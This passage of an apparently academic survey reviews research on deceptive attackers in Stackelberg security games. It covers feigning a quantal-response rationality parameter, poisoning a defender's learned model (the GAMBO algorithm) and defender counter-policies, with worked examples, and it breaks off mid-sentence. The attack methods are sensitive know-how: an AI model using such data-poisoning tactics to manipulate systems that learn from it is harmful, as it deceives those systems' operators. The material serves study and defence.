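The attackers studied in 2019 lied about their payoffs. Some defenders know roughly what an attacker wants but not how reliably it picks its best target. In the quantal response model, such a defender is uncertain about only one number, the rationality parameter λ. *Decoding the Imitation Security Game* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2020) studied an attacker who is perfectly rational but pretends not to be.

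They assume that one attacker carries out every attack on record. This attacker chooses a value of λ and draws its targets at random, with the probabilities that quantal response gives for that value. With enough attacks, the defender recovers the feigned λ from the data and plans for it. The attacker keeps attacking in the same way, so the defender's predictions stay accurate even though λ is feigned.

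### Which λ to feign

The paper's example has one guard and two targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's reward / penalty | 10 / −20 | 1 / −100 |
| Attacker's reward / penalty | 10 / 1 | 0 / −1 |

An attacker who always takes its best option strikes target 1 even when the guard is there, because getting caught at target 1 is worth 1 and a success at target 2 is worth nothing. The defender therefore keeps the guard at target 1 and gets 10. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to choose, the defender fits λ = 0 and moves the guard to target 2, because it could lose 100 there. The attacker's expected payoff rises from 1 to 4.5, and the defender's falls from 10 to −9.5.

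The attacker can do even better with a milder pretence. The defender leaves the guard at target 2 for every λ up to about 0.096. At that value the attacker strikes target 1 about three times in four and has an expected payoff of about 7.2, while the defender's is about −14.6. At higher values the defender starts to shift coverage towards target 1, and the attacker's payoff falls.

In general, the attacker solves

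$$\max_{\lambda}\; U^a(x^*(\lambda), \lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^*(\lambda) \in \arg\max_x U^d(x, \lambda)$$

where $U^a(x, \lambda)$ and $U^d(x, \lambda)$ are the two sides' expected utilities when the defender plays x and the attacker follows quantal response with parameter λ. The feigned value affects the attacker's payoff in two ways. It determines the defender's plan, and it determines how many attacks the attacker wastes on poor targets to keep up the act.

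The waste always shrinks as λ rises. For a fixed plan x, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\partial U^a(x, \lambda)}{\partial \lambda} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,k} q_i\, q_k \left( U^a_i(x_i) - U^a_k(x_k) \right)^2 \ge 0$$

Each term is a squared difference multiplied by two probabilities, so the sum cannot be negative. The sum equals the variance of the attacker's utility from one attack to the next. Raising λ moves attacks from targets worse than the attacker's current average to better ones, which helps the attacker more when the targets differ more. The slope is zero only if the plan makes all targets equally attractive. Most of the later results in this line of work rely on this property.

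The best lie is therefore a compromise between luring the guards away and attacking well. In the game with targets A and B from the earlier sections, the best value to feign is near λ = 3.7. The attacker then expects about 0.99, compared with 0.75 from honest play, and the defender's expected utility drops from −0.25 to about −0.41. The attacker could get 3/2 in the same game by lying about its payoffs. It gains much less here because it has to keep sending some attacks to B.

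There is no formula for the best λ, so the researchers tried two ways of searching for it. One computes the defender's best plan for each λ on a grid and keeps the λ that gives the attacker the highest payoff. The other replaces the defender's planning problem with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that any optimal plan must satisfy. Poor plans can satisfy them too, because the defender's problem has several local maxima, so the solution may pair a λ with a plan that the defender would never choose. In the experiments, the grid search found clearly better values of λ for the attacker to feign.

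According to the paper, the defender's loss can be arbitrarily large, which is true relative to honest play. But as long as the attacker keeps feigning poor judgement, the defender still gets at least its maximin guarantee, as it does when the attacker lies about payoffs. In the example above, that guarantee is about −15.2, and the attacker's best lie leaves the defender only slightly above it.

An attacker whose gains are exactly the defender's losses has no reason to feign a low λ. The defender's best plan against any feigned value is then also the plan that leaves the attacker the least at that value:

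$$\min_x U^a(x, \lambda) \;\le\; \min_x \max_i U^a_i(x_i)$$

The right-hand side is the attacker's payoff from playing honestly. But this result also requires the attacker to keep feigning poor judgement after the defender has fixed a plan. If it switched to its best target at that point, it would get at least its honest payoff, and usually more, because only the plan for an honest attacker minimises the value of its best target.

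### A plan for every value the defender might fit

A defender who expects the imitation can decide in advance which plan to play for each λ it might learn. Gan and colleagues proposed similar policies for attackers who lie about payoffs. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues divide the range of λ into intervals and assign one plan to each. The attacker knows the assignment, and its utility rises with λ for a fixed plan, so it will always feign the highest value in some interval. The defender therefore needs to consider only these values.

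For each of them, the defender works out the best result it could get if the attacker feigned that value. It does this in two steps:

- To every other interval it assigns the plan that gives the attacker the lowest utility there.
- To the chosen interval it assigns the plan that is best for itself, provided the attacker gets at least as much there as in any other interval.

It then keeps the value with the best result. Each problem is still hard, so the researchers solve it approximately, using a binary search over the defender's utility and replacing the curved functions with short straight segments. This took about 25 minutes for a game with 100 targets, while solving for all the plans at once took more than four hours for a game with 20 targets.

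In the example with two targets, the best policy is to guard target 1 whatever the record shows. Random attacks would then bring the attacker 0.5 on average instead of 1, so it has no reason to make them, and the defender gets its full 10. But this policy is optimal only if every sign of poor judgement in the record is feigned. If the attacker really were a poor judge, with the λ of 0.55 that Yang and colleagues fitted to their volunteers, the policy would give the defender about −30, while a plan made for that λ would give it about −5.

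The researchers tested both the deception and the defence on random games with 20 to 100 targets and enough guards to cover a fifth or two-fifths of them. Rewards ranged from 1 to 10 and penalties from −10 to −1. A covariance setting controlled how strongly the two sides' interests conflicted, from 0 (unrelated payoffs) to −0.8 (−1 would make the game zero-sum). The attacker could feign any λ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.2, and each average covered 100 games.

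The attacker gained significantly from the deception and the defender lost significantly, regardless of the number of targets. The paper plots these utilities but doesn't list them, so the size of the loss is hard to state precisely. The attacker feigned a low λ when the defender suspected nothing, and a higher one in games closer to zero-sum. The defender recovered much of its loss when it used the counter-policy, because the attacker then chose λ values close to 10, the highest allowed, and so played almost honestly.

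These tests favour the defence in one respect. The attacker chose from the same 51 values of λ that the defender used to build its policy, and the defender always learned exactly the value that the attacker feigned.

### When the fitted value misses the feigned one

Rangers don't find every snare, and a model fitted to a few attacks may be inaccurate even if the record is complete. Nguyen and Yadav (2022), in *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response*, studied an attacker who does not know exactly what the defender will learn. The article extends their conference paper, *The Risk of Attacker Behavioral Learning* (2022).

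If the attacker feigns $\lambda^{dec}$, the defender may fit any value within a distance δ of it, though never below zero. Both sides know δ, but the attacker does not know where in this range the fitted value will fall. The model assigns no probabilities, so the attacker prepares for the worst case:

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda^{dec} \le \lambda_{max}} \;\; \min_{|\lambda^{learnt} - \lambda^{dec}| \le \delta} U^a\!\left(x(\lambda^{learnt}),\, \lambda^{dec}\right)$$

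Here $x(\lambda^{learnt})$ is the plan of a defender who assumes the fitted λ is the true one, and $\lambda_{max}$ is the highest λ the attacker can feign.

To solve this, Nguyen and Yadav limit the fitted value to a finite grid and compute the defender's plan for each grid point in advance. As the feigned λ rises from zero, grid points enter and leave the range of values the defender might fit. Between these changes, the set of plans the attacker might face stays the same. In the paper's example, the possible fitted values are 0, 0.9, 1.7 and 2.3, δ is 0.5 and $\lambda_{max}$ is 2. Any feigned value below 0.4 can lead only to a fitted value of 0. Between 0.4 and 0.5 the defender might fit either 0 or 0.9, and above 0.5 a fitted value of 0 is no longer possible. The range from 0 to $\lambda_{max}$ splits into six such intervals.

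Within a stretch, the attacker's utility against every possible plan rises with the feigned λ, so the attacker's worst-case utility rises too. The best λ in each stretch is therefore at the upper end, and the attacker only has to compare these upper ends. The number of upper ends grows in proportion to the number of grid points, so the computation takes polynomial time. With a fine enough grid, the result comes as close as desired to the solution of the original problem.

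A fixed δ only roughly approximates the error of a real estimate. For n independent attacks, the standard error of the fitted λ is about $1/\sqrt{nV}$, where V is the variance of the attacker's utility across attacks, which also gives the slope in the monotonicity result. In the game with targets A and B, each covered half the time, the standard error after 100 attacks is about 0.21 for a feigned λ of 0.75 and about 0.47 for a feigned λ of 3. The error is larger at 3 because nearly all the attacks fall on A, and the rare attacks on B provide most of the information. The attacker can also narrow the range by attacking more often.

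Missed attacks can cause a different kind of error. If rangers are more likely to find snares in areas they patrol heavily, the record over-represents those areas and biases the fitted value in one direction. A range centred on the feigned value does not describe that error well.

### Two plans are enough

When the fitted value is uncertain, a policy with many plans might seem the natural choice. Nguyen and Yadav prove that the defender never needs more than two. It first solves

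$$\max_{x,\,\lambda}\; U^d(x, \lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^a(x, \lambda) \ge \min_{x'} U^a(x', \lambda_{max}), \quad 0 \le \lambda \le \lambda_{max}$$

and obtains a plan $x^*$ and a value $\lambda^*$. If $\lambda^*$ is the highest value the attacker can feign, the defender plays $x^*$ whatever it learns. Otherwise it plays $x^*$ when the fitted value is at most $\lambda^* + \delta$. Above that, it switches to a punishing plan, the one that gives the attacker the least when it feigns $\lambda_{max}$.

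An attacker who feigns $\lambda^*$ is certain to face $x^*$, since the fitted value cannot exceed $\lambda^* + \delta$. Feigning a lower value would lead to the same plan but waste more attacks. Feigning a higher value might trigger the punishing plan, under which the attacker gets at most the minimum on the right-hand side of the constraint. An attacker who judges each option by its worst case therefore feigns $\lambda^*$.

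The optimisation problem does not contain δ, so the defender's payoff is the same whether the data are plentiful or scarce. The uncertainty only determines where the defender switches plans. Nguyen and Yadav also prove that private information about how the fitted value relates to the feigned one would not help the defender. If the attacker can feign any λ up to infinity, the policy gives the defender at least its strong Stackelberg equilibrium payoff, because the equilibrium plan is one of the options in the optimisation. The defender therefore does at least as well against a deceptive attacker as against an honest, perfectly rational one.

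The paper's example shows what kind of arrangement this can produce. One guard protects three targets, with $\lambda_{max} = 3$ and δ = 0.25:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's reward / penalty | 2 / −1 | 3 / −2 | 1 / 0 |
| Attacker's reward / penalty | 2 / −3 | 1 / −2 | 3 / −3 |
| Coverage if the fitted λ is at most 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage if the fitted λ is above 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

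The attacker's best response is to feign λ = 0 and attack at random. It then expects 1.0, whereas the punishing plan would limit it to 0.33. The defender expects 0.67. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker would strike target 3, and the two sides would get about 0.33 and 0.44. Both do better under the policy. In effect, the attacker wastes a third of its attacks on a guarded target in exchange for the defender leaving the other two open.

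The defender cannot enforce that bargain. An attacker who feigned λ = 0 until the plan was in place and then struck target 3 every time would get 3, and the defender would get 0. That is less than both the equilibrium payoff and the maximin guarantee of about 0.17.

The policy also depends on the attacker's pessimism. Suppose the attacker cares about its average result, and the fitted value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. If it feigns λ = 0.15 instead of 0, it faces the punishing plan three times in eight, but its average rises from 1.0 to about 1.13 because it makes better use of the open targets the rest of the time. The defender's average drops from 0.67 to about 0.08. The proof holds whatever the defender knows about the error, but not if the attacker is willing to gamble on it.

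### How far scarce data protects the defender

Nguyen and Yadav ran their simulations on random games generated much as in 2020, with feigned values up to 5 in most tests and results averaged over 50 runs. An attacker who could foresee exactly what the defender would learn got 61% more utility by deceiving an unsuspecting defender than by playing honestly. With δ = 0.25, the attacker's utility was 4% lower, but still about 55% above honest play. In games with 60 targets, the attacker's utility fell linearly as δ grew, and the defender's rose.

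So this amount of uncertainty reduces the attacker's gain by about a tenth. Even that may overstate the loss, since an attacker who knew something about the likely errors could choose its λ for the best average result and give up less. Larger errors would protect the defender more, but would also give it a poor model of honest attackers. The simulations leave out this drawback, because the honest comparison assumes that the defender already knows it faces a perfectly rational attacker. A large error also removes the maximin floor, because the defender no longer plays its best plan against the attacker's actual behaviour.

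The two-plan policy significantly improved the defender's utility and helped much more than uncertainty did. For 100 targets, it took 13 seconds to compute, while the attacker's deception took about five minutes. Against this policy, the attacker did better when $\lambda_{max}$ was lower. An attacker who could credibly limit itself to poor choices would gain from doing so, because the defender would have fewer ways to steer it.

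The attacker might also not know the defender's payoffs, which it needs to predict how the defender will react to a feigned λ. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in general Stackelberg games, where the follower misleads the leader about its best responses. It shows that a follower who starts with no information about the leader's payoffs can learn the optimal manipulation from a number of queries polynomial in the size of the game. In each query, the follower responds in a contrived way and observes which strategy the leader commits to. For a poacher, one query would mean waiting for the park to revise its patrols, so even a modest number could take years. The attacker's ignorance may therefore protect a defender who rarely revises its plans, but it gives little protection if software updates them every day.

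A follower's manipulation can partly offset the leader's estimation error. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) analyses a repeated game with quadratic costs in which the follower has a limited budget for distorting what the leader observes. In one example, the leader's estimate is already biased and the follower's manipulation partly corrects it, which reduces the leader's losses. Whether this happens in security games is unknown.

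### One attacker behind the whole record

All these results for quantal response assume that every recorded attack comes from the same attacker. That might be reasonable if one organised group carries out nearly all the attacks in an area. But a wildlife park may have several poachers, and Nguyen, Sinha and He study that case, with one deceptive attacker among many.

The assumption that the attacker supplies all the data exaggerates the attacker's power over the model. An attacker who supplies the whole record can make the defender fit any λ. In the game with targets A and B, if the attacker supplied only a third of the record and the rest came from honest attackers who always struck A, at least two-thirds of the recorded attacks would fall on A. With both targets covered half the time, the fitted λ could not go below about 0.69.

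Assuming that one strategic attacker produces all the data also makes the defender's problem look easier than it is. Under that assumption, the record contains no honest behaviour, so the defender loses nothing by ignoring it or by punishing certain fitted values. If other attackers are present, the defender punishes them too. Suppose the attackers in the three-target example are all honest and have a true λ of 0.5. The defender fits that value, switches to the punishing plan in response, and gets about −0.19. A plan made for λ = 0.5 would have given it about 0.18. A defender who also faces honest attackers would rather estimate how they behave despite the distortion. Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021) attempt this in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*.

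A lone attacker also has a stronger reason to keep up the deception than one among many. If it abandons the feigned λ, all the new attacks contradict the defender's model, and the defender can respond at its next revision. A deceiver responsible for a small share of the attacks could return to its best target with less risk of being noticed. The models of 2020 and 2022 cannot represent the defender's response because, as Nguyen and Sinha note in *Behavioral Learning in Security Games* (2023), earlier work on this deception covers only one-shot games, in which the defender learns once and then plans once.

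## 2020: one deceptive attacker among many

A deceptive poacher who shares a park with honest ones controls only part of the data when rangers fit a single λ to all the snares they find. In a paper at the 2020 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Nguyen and colleagues asked how much harm such an attacker can still do.

### The partial deception model

In this model, all attackers have the same payoffs, which the defender knows, but they differ in how rationally they choose targets. The honest attackers choose by quantal response, with a λ unknown to the defender. One other attacker is perfectly rational. In the learning phase, it picks targets that will distort the defender's estimate of λ. In the planning phase, it attacks whichever target is then best for it.

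The defender therefore loses the maximin guarantee that it keeps when the attacker never stops feigning.

Suppose the defender has played M plans, and honest attackers struck target i a total of $n^m_i$ times under plan $x^m$. The deceptive attacker adds its own attacks, which brings the recorded counts to $z^m_i$. It chooses them to solve

$$\max_{z}\; \max_i\, U^a_i(x^*_i)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad z^m_i \ge n^m_i, \qquad \sum_i z^m_i \le (1+f) \sum_i n^m_i \quad \text{for every plan } m$$

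Here $x^*$ is the plan the defender computes from $\lambda^*$, the value it fits to the record z. Fitting λ and computing the plan are both optimisation problems, so the attacker's problem has two others nested inside it.

The constraints keep the honest attacks in the record and allow the deceptive attacker at most f attacks for each honest one. With an attack ratio f of 1/4, deceptive attacks make up at most a fifth of the record. The limit applies to each plan separately, so the attacker cannot make fewer attacks under one plan in order to exceed the limit under another.

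The objective counts only what the attacker earns in the planning phase. It omits what the attacker loses by making the misleading attacks, a loss that matters more when the attacker and defender play repeated rounds.

### Ten attacks out of sixty

A small example, computed from the model's formulas and not taken from the paper, shows the mechanism. It has the same guard and the same attacker payoffs as the earlier two-target game (3 from an unguarded A, 1 from an unguarded B, nothing if caught), but the defender now loses whatever the attacker gains.

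During the learning phase the defender covers each target half the time, so A is worth 1.5 to an attacker and B is worth 0.5. Honest attackers strike A 37 times and B 13 times, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.05. The rational attacker can add ten attacks to these 50, so f is 0.2 and one in six recorded attacks is its own. If it is honest, it attacks A all ten times.

| | Ten more attacks on A (honest) | No more attacks | Ten more attacks on B (deceptive) |
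|---|---|---|---|
| Record, A / B | 47 / 13 | 37 / 13 | 37 / 23 |
| Fitted λ | 1.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Coverage of A / B | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.87 / 0.13 | 1 / 0 |
| Rational attacker's payoff at B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Defender's average loss per attack | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The ten attacks on B make the attackers as a group look careless. The defender then expects many of them to attack A even when it is well guarded, and it would lose three times as much from an attack on A unguarded as from one on B unguarded, so it keeps the guard at A all the time. The rational attacker then attacks B, which is always open, and earns 1.00 per attack instead of 0.85. Nine attacks on B would have been enough to produce this result. The attacker gives up one point on each of the ten, so it needs 68 attacks in the planning phase to gain more than it lost.

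The last row of the table assumes that the rational attacker still makes one attack in six after the defender changes its plan. The poisoned model predicts an average loss of only 0.62, so the defender expects an improvement, but its losses rise, partly because the honest attackers also benefit from the new plan. They strike B more often than A, and the guard is never at B.

The defender would have been safer ignoring the record and using the maximin plan, which covers A three-quarters of the time and loses 0.75 per attack whatever the attackers do. Learning from the honest record reduces that loss by about 0.03 per attack, and learning from the poisoned record increases it by about the same amount.

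In this zero-sum game, the attacker benefits from lying only because it can stop pretending once the guard has moved.

The defender would have trouble noticing the false attacks. With 50 honest attacks, the standard error of the fitted λ is about 0.32. The drop from 1.05 to 0.48 is less than two standard errors, so honest attacks alone could have produced it by chance.

### How a minority moves the estimate

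One attack in six had a large effect here because some attacks influence the fit more than others. Differentiating the condition for the best-fitting λ gives the effect of one more attack on target i under plan m:

$$\frac{\partial \lambda^*}{\partial z^m_i} = \frac{U^a_i(x^m_i) - \bar{U}^a(x^m; \lambda^*)}{\sum_k N^k\, V^k}$$

Here $\bar{U}^a$ is the average utility the model predicts for attackers under plan m, $N^k$ is the number of recorded attacks under plan k, and $V^k$ is the variance the model predicts for the attackers' utility under plan k. An attack on a target with above-average utility raises the estimate of λ, and an attack on one with below-average utility lowers it. The estimate changes more when the target's utility is further from the average.

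In the example, the predicted average for the honest record is 1.24. A is only slightly better than that and B is much worse, so one more attack on A raises the fitted λ by about 0.027, while one more on B lowers it by about 0.077. A false attack on B therefore changes the fitted λ nearly three times as much as an honest one on A.

Butler and colleagues, whose 2021 defence tries to recover the honest attackers' λ from a poisoned record, worked out how far a deceptive attacker can push the estimate. The values it can make the defender fit form an unbroken interval. The highest value comes from putting all its attacks on the best target under each plan, which is exactly what an honest rational attacker would do. The lowest comes from putting them all on the worst target, and solves

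$$\sum_m N_h^m\, \bar{U}^a(x^m; \lambda_{min}) = \sum_m N_h^m\, \frac{\bar{U}^a(x^m; \lambda^{true}) + f \min_i U^a_i(x^m_i)}{1+f}$$

where $N_h^m$ is the number of honest attacks under plan m and $\lambda^{true}$ describes the honest attackers. The formula assumes enough honest attacks for their frequencies to match the model. Since honest play is at the top of the interval, every effective lie in this model makes the attackers look less rational than they are.

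The honest attackers' own judgement matters less than one might expect. The next table repeats the two-target calculation for four honest records of 50 attacks each. In each pair, the first figure is for ten more attacks on A and the second is for ten more on B.

| Honest record, A / B | λ of honest attackers | Fitted λ | Rational attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 | 0 | 0.34, 0 | 1.00, 1.00 |
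| 37 / 13 | 1.05 | 1.29, 0.48 | 0.85, 1.00 |
| 48 / 2 | 3.18 | 3.37, 1.39 | 0.79, 0.84 |
| 50 / 0 | infinite | infinite, 1.61 | 0.75, 0.83 |

In the bottom row, all the other attackers are perfectly rational, but ten attacks on B still reduce the estimate of λ from infinity to 1.61, because a very high λ would make even a few bad choices extremely unlikely. If the deceptive attacker makes a share s of the recorded attacks in this game, the fitted λ cannot exceed $\ln((1-s)/s)$, however rational the others are. The limit is about 2.2 for a share of 10% and 0.85 for a share of 30%. At a share of about 37%, the deceptive attacker can always get the defender to leave B completely open.

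In the top row, the rational attacker gains nothing by lying. The honest attackers already choose at random, and the defender keeps its guard at A whatever the rational attacker does. A low fitted λ is therefore not by itself evidence of deception.

### How GAMBO finds the best lie

The best lie is easy to find with two targets and one training plan, but with 40 targets and five plans, the attacker has 200 counts to choose. Nguyen and colleagues wrote an algorithm to choose them, GAMBO ("Gradient-based method for Attacker Manipulation of BehaviOr").

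GAMBO first lets the counts take any value, including fractions, because slopes make no sense for whole numbers. It then starts from some permitted record and improves it in small steps:

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi_Z\big(z_t + \gamma\, \nabla_z U^a\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_z U^a$ gives the rate at which the attacker's payoff changes with each count, and γ is the step size. A step may produce a record the attacker cannot create, such as one with too many attacks in total. The projection $\Pi_Z$ replaces such a record with the nearest permitted one.

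The counts affect the attacker's payoff only by changing λ, which changes the coverages. The chain rule splits the gradient accordingly:

$$\frac{\partial U^a}{\partial z^m_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial U^a}{\partial x^*_j}\; \frac{\partial x^*_j}{\partial \lambda^*}\; \frac{\partial \lambda^*}{\partial z^m_i}$$

The two-target game shows what one step does. Suppose the attacker starts with five attacks on each target, for a record of 42 and 18. The fitted λ is 0.85 and the coverage of A is 0.904. The attacker will strike B, so each extra point of coverage at A gains it a point. Raising λ by a small amount lowers the coverage of A by 0.18 times that amount. One more attack on A raises λ by 0.024, and one more on B lowers it by 0.056. Multiplying these slopes gives −0.0043 for an attack on A and 0.0101 for an attack on B. With a step size of 100, the algorithm moves to 4.57 attacks on A and 6.01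 on B, which is more than ten in total. The projection subtracts the same amount from both, leaving 4.28 and 5.72.

Further small steps move more attacks to B until it has 9.33 of them. At that point the defender covers A all the time, so further lies change nothing and the gradient is zero. Kinsey (2024), in a dissertation that restates the model, calls fractional attacks "nonsensical" but treats them as a mathematical convenience. Rounding makes little difference here, since nine attacks on B and one on A would earn the attacker 0.99.

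None of the three slopes can generally be found by differentiating a formula directly. The attacker's payoff is the value of its best target, and it has kinks where the best target changes. GAMBO smooths these kinks by having the attacker choose by quantal response with a very large λ, which is almost the same as always choosing the best target.

For the slope of λ with respect to the counts, it uses the implicit function theorem. The fitted λ has no explicit formula, but it satisfies a known equation, because the slope of the log-likelihood is zero there. If an equation G(λ, z) = 0 ties two quantities together, the theorem gives the slope of one with respect to the other as

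$$\frac{\partial \lambda^*}{\partial z^m_i} = -\,\frac{\partial G / \partial z^m_i}{\partial G / \partial \lambda^*}$$

Carrying out this division gives the formula for the influence of a single attack.

The slope of the coverages with respect to λ is the hardest of the three. If two local peaks in the defender's planning problem tied for highest, the attacker could not predict from λ which of the two plans it would face, and a tiny change in λ might make the defender jump from one to the other. In that case the slope would not exist, so Nguyen and colleagues first had to prove that the best plan is unique.

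Their proof builds on GOSAQ, an algorithm that Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012) published in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*. GOSAQ is a binary search over the defender's utility, and at each step it asks whether any plan gives the defender at least some value r. Multiplying the condition by the denominator of the quantal response formula turns the question into whether

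$$\min_x \sum_i e^{\lambda U^a_i(x_i)} \big(r - U^d_i(x_i)\big) \le 0$$

This function still has an awkward shape, but a change of variables corrects it:

$$y_i = e^{-\lambda (R^a_i - P^a_i)\, x_i}$$

As a function of y, the sum contains only multiples of $y_i$ and positive multiples of $y_i \ln y_i$, so it is strictly convex and has exactly one minimum.

It follows that the defender's optimal plan is unique. Let $r_{max}$ be the highest utility the defender can achieve, and suppose two plans both achieve it. When $r = r_{max}$, both plans make the sum zero. No plan can make it negative, because that plan would give the defender more than $r_{max}$. Both plans therefore minimize the sum, and only one plan can do that, so they must be the same plan.

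The argument holds only if λ is above zero. If λ is zero, attacks fall evenly on all targets. A guard may then be equally useful at two of them, so the defender can have several best plans.

GAMBO can now apply the implicit function theorem to the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions of the convex problem. It adds one equation that sets r equal to the utility the plan achieves, because the defender's best achievable utility depends on λ and r must therefore change with it. The result is a linear system with 3T + 2 equations, or 122 for 40 targets, and its solution contains the slope of every coverage.

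The gradient method may stop at a local maximum that depends on where it starts, so the deceptive attacks it finds may hurt the defender more than honest attacks would without being the most harmful possible. The gains measured with it are best read as a lower limit on what an attacker could get.

The gradient method may also be more complex than this model needs. All 200 counts affect the defender only through one number, λ. Butler and colleagues showed that the attacker can reach any λ in an interval, so it could compute the defender's plan for a fine grid of values in that interval, pick the value that benefits it most, and choose attacks that produce it. A gradient method would be more useful for a behaviour model with several parameters, such as SUQR, where a grid quickly becomes too large. However, the uniqueness proof covers only plain quantal response.

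### What the simulations found

Nguyen and colleagues tested the deception on games with payoffs from GAMUT, a program that generates test games. For each game, they drew five defender plans at random and simulated 50 honest attacks against each, all from one attacker following quantal response with a fixed λ. They then used GAMBO to choose the deceptive attacks. For comparison, they ran the same games with a rational attacker who did not deceive. The main results are for games with 40 targets, and each point on the charts is an average over more than 3,000 games.

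The deceptive attacker's share of the recorded attacks ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. It adds about 28 attacks to the 250 honest ones at a share of 0.1, and 2,250 at 0.9. The upper end of the range is therefore closer to the earlier models with a single attacker than to a park with many poachers.

Deception raised the rational attacker's average utility and lowered the defender's, and the paper calls both effects significant. It presents them in charts, with no table or percentages, and the axis scales give only a rough idea of their size. When the honest λ varies, the axis marks run from 2 to 8 for the attacker's average utility and from −4 to 1 for the defender's.

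The attacker's gain is less surprising than the defender's loss. The attacker can always choose to attack honestly, so its best lie can never leave it worse off in the planning phase. The defender does not have to lose, because the two sides' interests need not be strictly opposed and a lie can sometimes help both. In simulations of random security games, however, the defender loses on average.

As the deceptive attacker's share grew, its utility quickly rose and the defender's quickly fell. Some of the defender's decline would occur even if the attacker were honest. The defender's utility is averaged over all attackers, and a larger share for this rational attacker presumably means more well-chosen attacks in the planning phase. The effect of deception is the difference in utility between the deceptive and honest cases at the same share.

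The researchers also varied the honest attackers' λ from 0 to 10. The rational attacker earned most when λ was close to zero. As λ rose, its utility fell and the defender's rose, both steeply at first and then more slowly. Nguyen and colleagues say this is because attackers who choose almost at random have less influence on what the defender learns. The two-target game suggests another reason. When the honest attackers choose at random, the defender already plans for careless attackers, so a rational one does well without lying. In that game, the rational attacker's payoff falls in the same way as λ rises, whether or not it lies, so its high utility at low λ does not mean that lying gains it the most there.

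The low end of the range matters most in practice, because the values fitted to human players were below 1. Yang and colleagues used one of these values, 0.76, to test GOSAQ with rewards from 1 to 10 and penalties from −10 to −1. If the GAMUT payoffs are similar in size, most of the charts show honest attackers who choose far more carefully than the human players did.

The fitted λ behaved as the theory predicts. When the rational attacker was honest, the estimate rose gradually with that attacker's share of the record and with the honest attackers' λ. When the rational attacker lied, it could push the estimate down to a very small value. For scale, the charts' axes for the fitted λ run to 20 when the honest attackers' λ varies and to 15 when the share varies.

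Adding guards helped the defender and hurt the attacker, roughly in proportion. But varying the number of guards from a tenth to six-tenths of the number of targets made almost no difference to the fitted λ, so extra guards limit the damage without making the defender's model harder to poison.

Computing the deception takes little time. On charts for 20, 40 and 60 targets, the time axis ends at 60 seconds when the honest attackers' λ varies and at 100 seconds when the share of deceptive attacks varies. Running time was longest when deceptive and honest attacks were equally numerous. It increased as the honest attackers' λ rose to about 2, then levelled off. According to the paper's text, a game with 200 targets took about ten minutes.

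The simulations compare a deceived defender with one whose rational attacker is honest. They omit a comparison that a park manager would want, with a defender who ignores the record and plays the maximin plan. In the two-target game, the defender would have done better by ignoring the record. Whether this is common in games with 40 targets remains open.

### What the deceptive attacker has to know

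The optimisation treats the honest counts $n^m_i$ as given, so the attacker must know or be able to predict how often the others struck each target under each plan. It must also know the defender's payoffs and learning method, and the plans in the training record. A criminal group with an informer might have some of this information, but a lone poacher would probably have to guess at most of it.

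In the two-target game, the deceptive attacker can do well by guessing how the honest attacks are split between the targets. If 41 of them had fallen on A, putting its own ten attacks on B would have earned it 0.92 in the planning phase, compared with 0.83 for honesty. With 33 on A, it would have earned 1.00, compared with 0.89. The attacker needs to know only that looking careless will draw the guard away from B. In games where a moderate λ serves it better than the lowest one, it could push the learned λ too low, so accurate counts would be more useful.

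The attacker must also predict the defender's plan. GAMBO assumes that the defender finds the true optimum for the fitted λ, but a defender who searches from random starting points may settle on a different plan each time. Such a defender might be harder to manipulate, but its patrols would be weaker against every attacker. Yang and colleagues found that this kind of search produced clearly worse plans than GOSAQ, and that its results got worse quickly as the number of targets grew.

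Real patrols also have scheduling constraints. An air marshal who covers two flights needs the second to leave from where the first one lands. As Yang and colleagues point out, such constraints can destroy the convexity that GOSAQ depends on, and then the uniqueness proof no longer applies. The attacker can still poison the record, because an attack's influence on λ doesn't depend on schedules. But GAMBO could no longer reliably compute how the coverages respond.

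The assumption that all attackers share the same payoffs is also restrictive. One poacher may hunt elephants for ivory while another sets snares for meat. If the defender assumes that everyone wants ivory, an honest attack on a target with no ivory would look like a mistake and lower the fitted λ without any deception. A defender using this model cannot tell whether such an attack reflects different preferences, poor judgement or deception.

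Finally, the attacker expects the defender to trust the record. Kinsey describes this using cognitive hierarchy theory, which sorts players by how many steps of their opponents' reasoning they anticipate. A level-1 defender fits a model and plans for it, and the deceptive attacker is a level-2 player who exploits this. Studies of human players in other games suggest that most people reason only a few levels deep, which makes this assumption a plausible starting point. A defender who suspects deception can reason one level further and allow for it in the estimate, but cannot tell from the fitted λ alone whether anyone has lied.

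## 2021: recovering honest behaviour from a poisoned record

At a conference on game theory and security in October 2021, Butler and colleagues presented a method for a defender who suspects that some recorded attacks were meant to mislead. The defender works out which kinds of honest behaviour could have produced the record, then plans for the worst of these possibilities. The defender could instead ignore the record and play the maximin strategy, but would then learn nothing from the honest attacks. In *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making*, Kinsey (2024) restates the method and notes that researchers have studied attackers' deception much more than ways to counter it.

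The setting is the partial deception model of 2020, but the defender now also knows f, the ratio of deceptive to honest attacks.

### Reasoning backwards from the fitted λ

Butler and colleagues build on their Theorem 1, which gives the interval of λ values that a deceptive attacker can make the defender fit for a given honest λ. In the two-target zero-sum game, with 37 honest attacks on A, 13 on B and f = 0.2, that interval runs from 0.48 to 1.29.

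A defender who knows f can run the calculation in reverse. The fitted model matches the average utility of the recorded attacks, so the honest attackers' utility, averaged over the training plans, must satisfy

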